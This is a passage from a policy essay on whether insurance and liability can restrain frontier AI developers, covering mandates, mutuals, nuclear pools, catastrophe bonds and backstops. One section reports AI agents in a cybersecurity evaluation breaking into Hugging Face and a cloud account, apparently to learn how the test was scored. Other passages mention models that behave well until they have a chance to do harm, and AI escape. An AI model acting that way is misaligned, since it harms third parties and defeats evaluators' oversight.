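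Anthropic can afford large losses without insurance. It had about $131 billion on hand, by the reckoning of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The copyright settlement is a small part of that:

$1.5 billion ÷ $131 billion ≈ 1.1%

Anthropic could pay the judgments in ordinary lawsuits, even very expensive ones, as Alphabet could for Waymo. But much of its cash is already earmarked, because it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A catastrophe that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would exceed both its insurance and its savings.

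OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored setting up captives, insurers that companies own themselves, according to CSIS. A captive can make a company set money aside for future losses, but it does not bring in an outsider who could object to a risky release. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold a model if its evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing. In that account, Anthropic makes the decision itself, and insurers only provide money, which may not be enough.

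Developers also limit what they owe to business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the hardware chain paid $60,000 a year for its chatbot's model, it could recover at most:

$60,000 ÷ $550,000 ≈ 11%

of its loss from the drain-cleaning claim, even if the model was entirely at fault. With CG 40 47 on its policy, the chain would have to find the other $490,000. The cap binds only the chain, so the injured customer could still try to sue OpenAI directly, though he would have to show that OpenAI was legally responsible for what the shop's chatbot told him.

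The big developers promise to protect business customers from claims that a model's output infringes copyright, which is the risk that has cost developers the most so far. But they leave customers with many other risks, including injury, discrimination and defamation. This weakens the developers' financial reason to prevent those harms, and insurers don't restore it by excluding AI from customers' policies.

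### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and called the incident "unprecedented" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake*, 2026). The models had also got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud computing platform (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the break-in and found that about 700 agents took part during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

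The State of California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). No insurance claim over the break-in has become public, but this is weak evidence that nobody has made one, since companies seldom announce their claims. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI's own policies would cover the incident.

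Without the policies, one can only work out which kinds of insurance might pay and what the insurers would dispute:

| Who might claim | Insurance that might pay | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, for investigation and repairs | Its own cyber policy | Whether the policy excludes AI |
| Modal's customer | Its own cyber policy | How much it lost, and who should have secured the account |
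| OpenAI, if victims seek damages | Technology or cyber liability insurance | What OpenAI knew beforehand |
| OpenAI, for California's lawsuit | Possibly the same policies, for legal costs | Whether the law allows insurance to pay any penalties |

The standard AI exclusions would probably make little difference to a claim over a computer break-in. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers injury to people and damage to objects, and a break-in usually causes neither. A cyber policy is a better fit because it normally covers unauthorised access, whether or not a person carried it out.

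Insurers also refuse to pay for harm that the customer intended. The break-in was deliberate in the sense that the agents worked towards it, but OpenAI described it as inadvertent. Courts usually ask what the insured company intended, which should help OpenAI, but they have rarely had to decide how that rule applies to software that makes its own plans.

The insurance press quickly treated the incident as a problem for cyber insurers. Garlick (2026), in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*, asked whether cyber insurance was ready. Snape (2026), in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*, reported that claims could become more frequent. If cyber insurers pay, the victims will at first bear the cost through their premiums, although the failure was OpenAI's.

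Hugging Face's insurer could then sue OpenAI to recover the money, as British insurers can sue the maker of a self-driving car. The liability cap in OpenAI's customer terms should not prevent this, because the claim would be about a break-in, not a service Hugging Face had bought. Such a lawsuit would give OpenAI a financial reason to contain its agents better, though the insurer would have the same trouble with evidence and cost as a car insurer suing a manufacturer.

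OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May, nearly two months before the main attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). If OpenAI knew about this when it last renewed a policy and did not tell the insurer, the insurer might refuse to pay.

An insurer that could change its terms only at annual renewal would have had about a 16% chance of a renewal falling in those two months.

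## Could insurance restrain a frontier AI developer?

Insurers currently have too little money at stake in frontier AI to care much what developers release. Several scholars propose to change this by requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Their critics reply that the US government once relied on insurers to improve computer security and that this didn't work.

Some of the advocates would benefit from a mandate. Trout, Dattani and Kvist work for the AI insurance company AIUC, though Trout finished his main research before joining and AIUC did not fund it. Gabriel Weil is a law professor at the University of Houston whose biography lists no affiliation with an insurer, though he has written a paper with employees of one. The leading sceptics, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, are also academics.

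### Weil's case for compulsory cover

Weil's proposal responds to another form of private oversight. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Connecticut has created a pilot in which up to five private organisations could certify AI companies. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities shopped around for a lenient rating agency, and he expects AI developers to do the same.

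An insurer that is too lenient about safety has to pay the resulting claims. Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, while the insurers would judge which developers were safe. They could hire the same experts an auditor would. They would base prices on what they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely a model is used. Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company, but a major new training run would trigger a fresh assessment. Developers would pay more if their systems were hard to evaluate, so they would have a reason to make evaluation easier.

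One of Weil's templates is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed it from 1894 because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt. A rogue frontier AI model, by contrast, can attack a company that never bought it.

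The record of IIHS, his other model, supports only part of his argument. Insurers paid for honest tests, but manufacturers responded because buyers saw the ratings, which mostly concerned the buyers' own safety. By Weil's reasoning about toasters, that pressure would be weak for frontier AI. The IIHS ratings he cites for pedestrian crash prevention are a closer match because they concern people outside the car. IIHS also never depended on insurers refusing to cover badly rated cars, so it is a better precedent for publishing safety ratings of AI models than for making developers buy insurance.

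AIUC's founders and Trout use older examples. Trout and colleagues write that in 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia that encouraged people to build in brick. A brick house also protects the houses next door, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from it than the owner does. Likewise, an insurer that covered every frontier developer would have reason to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund because its rivals would share the benefit. But an AI insurer would have to act before the first catastrophe, whereas Philadelphia's insurers had enough fires to learn from.

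### Trout's narrower mandate

Trout thinks a broad mandate with low limits would be worse than one requiring the largest developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Customers already punish a company whose product doesn't work, so insurers have less to correct in ordinary product failures. Under his proposal, a single specialised insurer would cover all of these developers, and a developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns.

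The specialist would ideally be a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that a mutual would be independent enough to restrain its members because no single developer would control the board. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) adds that a mutual could enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for research. If developers refused to form one, Trout would have the government require the cover and more or less force insurers to provide it jointly.

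He expects developers to take too little care on their own, partly because they are racing each other and partly because of the "winner's curse". Suppose a certain kind of model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and five developers estimate that chance at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Their average estimate is about right, but the developer that releases first is likely to be the one that thinks the chance is 0.5%. An insurer that covered all five could see that this developer was unusually optimistic.

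A mutual would have weaknesses too. Federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so a mutual would need a documented reason to refuse to cover a developer, and the developer could challenge that reason in court. Five companies racing each other might also agree on weak standards, because each would have to meet whatever it imposed on the others.

### The cyber insurance precedent

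In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), officials and insurers hoped that insurers would use their claims records to find out which safeguards worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry.

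If AI insurers also based premiums on revenue alone, safety would not affect the price. Suppose an insurer charges developers 0.1% of revenue. Two developers that each have revenue of $10 billion would each pay $10 million, even if one of them spent $200 million more on safety.

Cyber insurers priced this way because they found it hard to tell how secure a customer was. They relied on questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second check at login) even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. An insurer that made more intrusive checks risked losing customers to a rival. Old claims were also a poor guide to new attacks. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums afterwards, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*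 (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

Insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied after a breach sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because someone suing the company could use the report against it.

Trout accepts that this happened but thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire, and they have agreed on some safeguards to require, including multi-factor authentication. He also defends crude pricing, because a premium that follows revenue or the scale of deployment still rises as a company takes on more risk, and because cyber insurance has been profitable. But insurers can profit by charging enough on average, even if their customers are as easy to hack as before. A premium of 0.1% of revenue would also hardly slow a company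 whose revenue was growing quickly.

The two sides agree that companies should have to report incidents. Congress did not require this for important cyber incidents until 2022, two decades after California's first data breach law, and Schwarcz and Wolff think the government wasted much of that time waiting for insurers to collect the data. Both sides also welcome California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to report their risks and safeguards, but its penalties are small. The maximum is $1 million for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

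CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and AI insurers may not have that long to learn. The Geneva Association found that generative AI fails three of the nine tests of insurability and is under strain on five, so it clearly passes only one.

### Why premiums would miss the largest risks

Weil concedes that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme risks. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is:

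0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

If its policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is:

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year

The insurer therefore has a financial reason to care about only 0.1% of the expected harm. The developer has much more to lose. The table assumes the developer has $131 billion on hand, Mowshowitz's figure for Anthropic, and could spend all of it on damages.

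| Who bears the loss | Share of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Developer | $131 billion | $131 million |
| Victims and taxpayers | $868 billion | $868 million |

The stock market valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Even a developer worth $1 trillion, with $300 million of cover, has cover equal to 0.03% of its value, so it is in effect almost entirely self-insured. Sellers reports that Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without a cap.

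A compulsory $1 billion policy would therefore give the developer little extra financial reason to be careful. It could still help if the insurer judged the risk more soberly than the developer did, which is Trout's point about optimism.

The amount of cover matters when safety is expensive. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of catastrophe. It prevents $500 million in expected harm, so it is well worth having. But it saves the developer only $65.5 million and the insurer $0.5 million, which together is less than it costs. For the safeguard to pay for itself, the developer and insurer together would need to have $200 billion at stake:

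0.5 × 0.001 × $200 billion = $100 million

If the developer contributed $131 billion, the policy would have to cover the other $69 billion, which is 230 times the $300 million in coverage that OpenAI reportedly had. This gap is why Trout wants a deep mandate, but it would also make the mandate very hard to satisfy.

Weil's main reply is that many precautions prevent small losses as well as catastrophes. Better containment of AI agents might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and would also help prevent a far more dangerous escape. If the $100 million safeguard reduced ordinary claims by $40 million a year, the total saving would be $106 million even with the $1 billion policy. By trying to reduce ordinary claims, the insurer would then also reduce the risk of a catastrophe it had not priced.

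This works only when small and large failures have the same causes. A model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon might cause no insurance claims before the attack. The same is true of a model that behaves well until it has an exceptional opportunity to do harm. An insurer that judged risk mainly by past claims could give the developer of either model a discount.

For extreme risks, Weil also wants insurers to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones, with continued government oversight. He admits that an insurer has no more at stake in these risks than a paid auditor. His objection to developers choosing their own auditors therefore also applies to their choice of insurer, unless officials can recognise a bad assessment. Recognising one would require some of the expertise his plan was meant to make unnecessary.

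### Cars and frontier AI compared

Frontier developers differ from ordinary car owners in most of the ways that have helped car insurers understand and reduce risk.

| | Cars | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of losses | About 25,000 property damage claims a year per million cars | Few known incidents, and catastrophes may have no precedent |
| Policyholders | Millions of households | A handful of companies |
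| Shared failure | Drivers seldom all make the same mistake at once | One faulty model can affect thousands of businesses |
| Speed of change | Cars stay on the road for many years | Models can change within months |
| Who holds the data | Insurers, which pool their claims | Mostly developers |
| Who is harmed | People in the car and others on the road | Often people who never bought the product |

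Waiting for claims would teach an insurer almost nothing about catastrophes. If five developers each had a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of causing one, the probability of a decade with none would be:

0.999^50 ≈ 95%

If the risk were ten times greater, the probability would still be:

0.99^50 ≈ 61%

A quiet decade would therefore do little to distinguish a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk.

An AI insurer could learn in other ways. Trout points out that experts can cheaply attack a working AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. An insurer with only five customers could also examine each of them closely. But each might provide a fifth of its income, so the insurer would be reluctant to refuse any of them.

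The last row of the table partly supports Weil. States require drivers to carry liability insurance mainly to protect other people, and the same reasoning applies to a developer whose model could harm strangers. But no available policy could cover most of the harm from an AI catastrophe, as a car policy can for an ordinary crash.

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crashes of automated cars may be an exception to their argument, because they are visible and could become frequent enough to model. Robotaxi operators also resemble AI developers more than ordinary drivers do, since there are few of them and each runs the same software across a fleet. Yet no insurer is known to have stopped a robotaxi launch. Better data would help an insurer price AI coverage, but would not give it power over a developer that could do without insurance.

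### Insurance depends on liability

An insurance mandate would do little if courts rarely held developers liable, because their insurers would then have little to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to California's advisers in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The advisers had suggested that insurance could make companies bear their costs without liability.

The Trump administration has favoured liability over new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing law would work better (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's new AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and remedy the harm.

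But courts have set few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide the blame between a developer and its customer. Suppose a business tells an AI agent to find out what a rival charges, and the agent breaks into the rival's computers. A court might blame the business for giving the instruction, the developer for training an agent that would do this, or both. An insurer that can't predict the ruling has to charge for the legal uncertainty as well as the danger, and may save more money by hiring good lawyers than by hiring safety engineers.

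Trout would make developers liable for certain catastrophes even if nobody could prove they were careless. He cites as a precedent workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made US employers responsible for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Better machinery and changes in the kinds of work people did may explain part of that fall.

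Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, objects that this kind of liability can be expensive for the people it is supposed to help. In the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, posted by Robinette, he notes that many injured people already have health insurance. If the company is liable too, its insurer covers the same injury again, and customers pay for both policies through premiums and higher prices. If strict liability prevented $20 million of injuries a year but added $30 million to what customers pay for insurance, they would be $10 million worse off.

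This is a good objection to making developers insure every injury that a chatbot might cause. It is weaker against Trout's mandate, which concentrates on catastrophes. Few people have insurance that would fully compensate them for a collapse of the power grid, and many victims would not be customers paying the higher prices.

### Paying for the largest losses

Even supporters of AI insurance expect catastrophes to need separate arrangements. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if the industry coordinated. For the largest risks, it suggests arrangements such as a developers' mutual, bonds or government support. The main options differ in which harms they cover and what legal provisions they require.

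| Remedy | Harms it reaches | What it needs from the law |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | Catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, up to the mutual's funds | Tolerance from antitrust authorities, and perhaps a mandate |
| Nuclear-style pool | Large accidents, up to the limits of insurance and later charges | Compulsory cover, clear liability and power to charge every member |
| Shared liability | Losses that one developer cannot pay but its rivals can | Rules on who belongs, what triggers payment and how to divide it |
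| Catastrophe bonds | Defined events, up to the amount investors put in | Nothing if voluntary; a licence condition if compulsory |
| Government backstop | Losses too large for insurers, up to any cap | Public money and a way to recover it |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Catastrophes that nearly happened | Awards far larger than the actual damage |

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the nuclear insurance arrangement that AI proposals most often copy. Nuclear operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which led insurers to form a pool, according to Aashish Reddy. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator has to contribute afterwards. This gave operators a reason to care about each other's safety, which was part of why they created an industry body to set standards and inspect plants.

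Trout reports that serious safety incidents at US nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers much of the credit. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant one incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200 years. By Trout's account, the insurers were roughly right, which is good evidence that they can price a new technology with very little data.

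It is hard to show that insurers made nuclear plants safer. Federal regulators license and inspect reactors and can shut them down, so insurers were never the only restraint. Many electricity companies also served separate regions and could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and a rival might use an inspection to learn their secrets. The Price-Anderson Act also limits the nuclear industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the limit.

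**Shared liability.** *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the harm, other developers should contribute to the rest. Suppose five developers can each pay $150 billion, and one causes $1 trillion of harm. It pays $150 billion and the other four pay a total of $600 billion, leaving $250 billion unpaid. Victims receive five times as much as they would from the responsible developer alone.

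The developer that caused the harm still loses only $150 billion, so the rule does not directly give it more reason to be careful. The rule helps only if rivals can discover the danger and make the developer stop. As evidence that competitors can cooperate, Friedman notes that many large US law firms insure each other through mutuals. But an AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every other developer just when they had to pay, whereas one law firm's mistake is unlikely to reduce the value of all the others.

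Friedman would charge riskier developers a larger share, judging risk by figures such as computing power and AI revenue. These mostly measure a company's size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Neither could reduce its share much by improving its safeguards.

**Catastrophe bonds.** Insurers already use these for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI:

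1. A developer sets up a separate company that sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors interest each year.
3. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year, and would want four to six times that amount on top:

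2% + 4 × 2% = 10%

2% + 6 × 2% = 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support bonds worth about $350–500 million, which would cover at most 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss. The market might grow to $3–5 billion within years, but that would still cover no more than 0.5%. The money would at least be safely set aside, whereas a developer's shares might be worth very little after a catastrophe.

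Developers that scored as safer on an independent index would pay less interest. But if the safest paid 10% and the riskiest 14%, the difference on $100 million of bonds would be only $4 million a year. No frontier developer would delay a model to save that. The index would also have the problem that Weil sees in credit ratings, unless someone other than the developers chose and paid its producers.

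It is also hard to decide when an AI bond should pay out. If payment depends on a court deciding who was responsible, it could take years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would allow faster payment but might not be met in a real catastrophe. AI bonds would also be less attractive to investors than hurricane bonds, because technology shares would probably fall at the same time as the bonds lost value.

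**Government backstops.** After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many of them limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires certain insurers to offer the cover and shares their largest losses. Suppose insurers pay the first $1 billion of a $10 billion loss and 20% of the rest. They would pay:

$1 billion + 0.2 × $9 billion = $2.8 billion

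The government would pay the other $7.2 billion. If total losses were below a legal threshold, it would recover much or all of that money through surcharges on commercial insurance.

A government backstop like the one for terrorism insurance would weaken an AI developer's incentive to prevent harm, because the developer would expect to pay less for any harm it caused. Terrorism insurance doesn't have this problem because the businesses that buy it are potential victims, and helping their insurers doesn't encourage terrorists. Charging developers in advance according to their risk would help, but the government would have to estimate that risk. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes limiting federal support to the most extreme losses, with compulsory private insurance and an industry pool covering smaller ones.

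The terrorism programme also has an annual limit of $100 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) cite a modelled attack on nuclear power plants that would cost more than $240 billion, so at least $140 billion would go unpaid. Weil notes that Congress could set a higher limit for AI.

Carpenter and colleagues are more interested in the programme's annual loss-estimation exercise, and want a similar one for AI catastrophes. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers in the market to estimate their losses. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider. The programme costs only $4–7 million a year to run. An AI exercise would not restrain a developer directly, and the estimates could be badly wrong. But insurers and officials would learn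 which losses nobody had planned to pay for, without first having to settle who was liable.

**Punitive damages for near misses.** Weil's own remedy for extreme risks would punish a developer when its practices nearly cause a catastrophe, so that it pays for the danger while it still has the money. In the earlier example, the expected harm was $1 billion a year. If the developer had a near miss once every ten years on average, each award would have to be:

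$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

Anthropic could pay that, but if near misses came only once a century, each award would have to be $100 billion, which would take most of its cash. The awards would have to be larger still if some near misses stayed secret, and awards that large would give developers a strong reason to hide near misses.

US courts would struggle to make awards this large. If a near miss caused $50 million of actual damage, Florida's usual cap of three times compensation would limit punitive damages to $150 million. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards should exceed a single-digit multiple of compensation, which would allow about $450 million, less than 5% of the $10 billion needed.

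A court would also have to decide how close the developer had come to causing a catastrophe. For the Hugging Face break-in, one expert might put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and another at one in a million, and the right award would differ by a factor of a thousand. To take Waymo's cars off the freeways after a series of near misses, California's DMV needed only the legal power to stop them and a judgment that they were too dangerous to continue, not an estimate of those odds.
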